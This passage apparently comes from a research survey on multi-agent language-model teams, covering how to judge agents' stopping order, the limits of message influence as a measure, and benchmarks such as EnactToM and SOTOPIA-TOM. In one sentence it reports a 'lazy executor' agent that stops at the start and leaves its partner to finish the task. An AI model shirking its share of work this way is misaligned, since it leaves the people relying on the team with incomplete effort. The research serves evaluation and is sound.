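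It is hard to judge whether agents stop in the right order without knowing what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can calculate the best joint stopping rule for a large task, but researchers could rerun a sample of cases and make the first agent to stop continue for one more step. If the improvement in the team's result usually outweighs the extra computation, that agent is stopping too early. A lazy executor is an extreme case, since it stops at the start and leaves its partner to finish the task.

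Influence is an imperfect measure of a message's worth, because a misleading message can change the receiver's next step a great deal and a useful confirmation may change nothing. It also can't show that an agent should have sent a message sooner, which was the problem in several failures in EnactToM's household tasks. EnactToM limits the number of messages, and SOTOPIA-TOM scores how quickly agents get information, so both penalise some wasted communication indirectly. Neither gives separate scores for duplicated effort or for which agent stops first, and nor do the benchmarks that ReMA, Yang and Thomason, and the Meta researchers used.

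The agents in ReMA, Dr. MAMR and Yang and Thomason's main experiments were also copies of one model, which makes a partner's habits easy to learn. A harder test would vary the partner, for example by using one that always verifies its work and one that never does. An agent should check more when working with the second, but it first has to work out which partner it has. Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent made a similar inference about its partner's order of theory of mind, though it faced no penalty for thinking.
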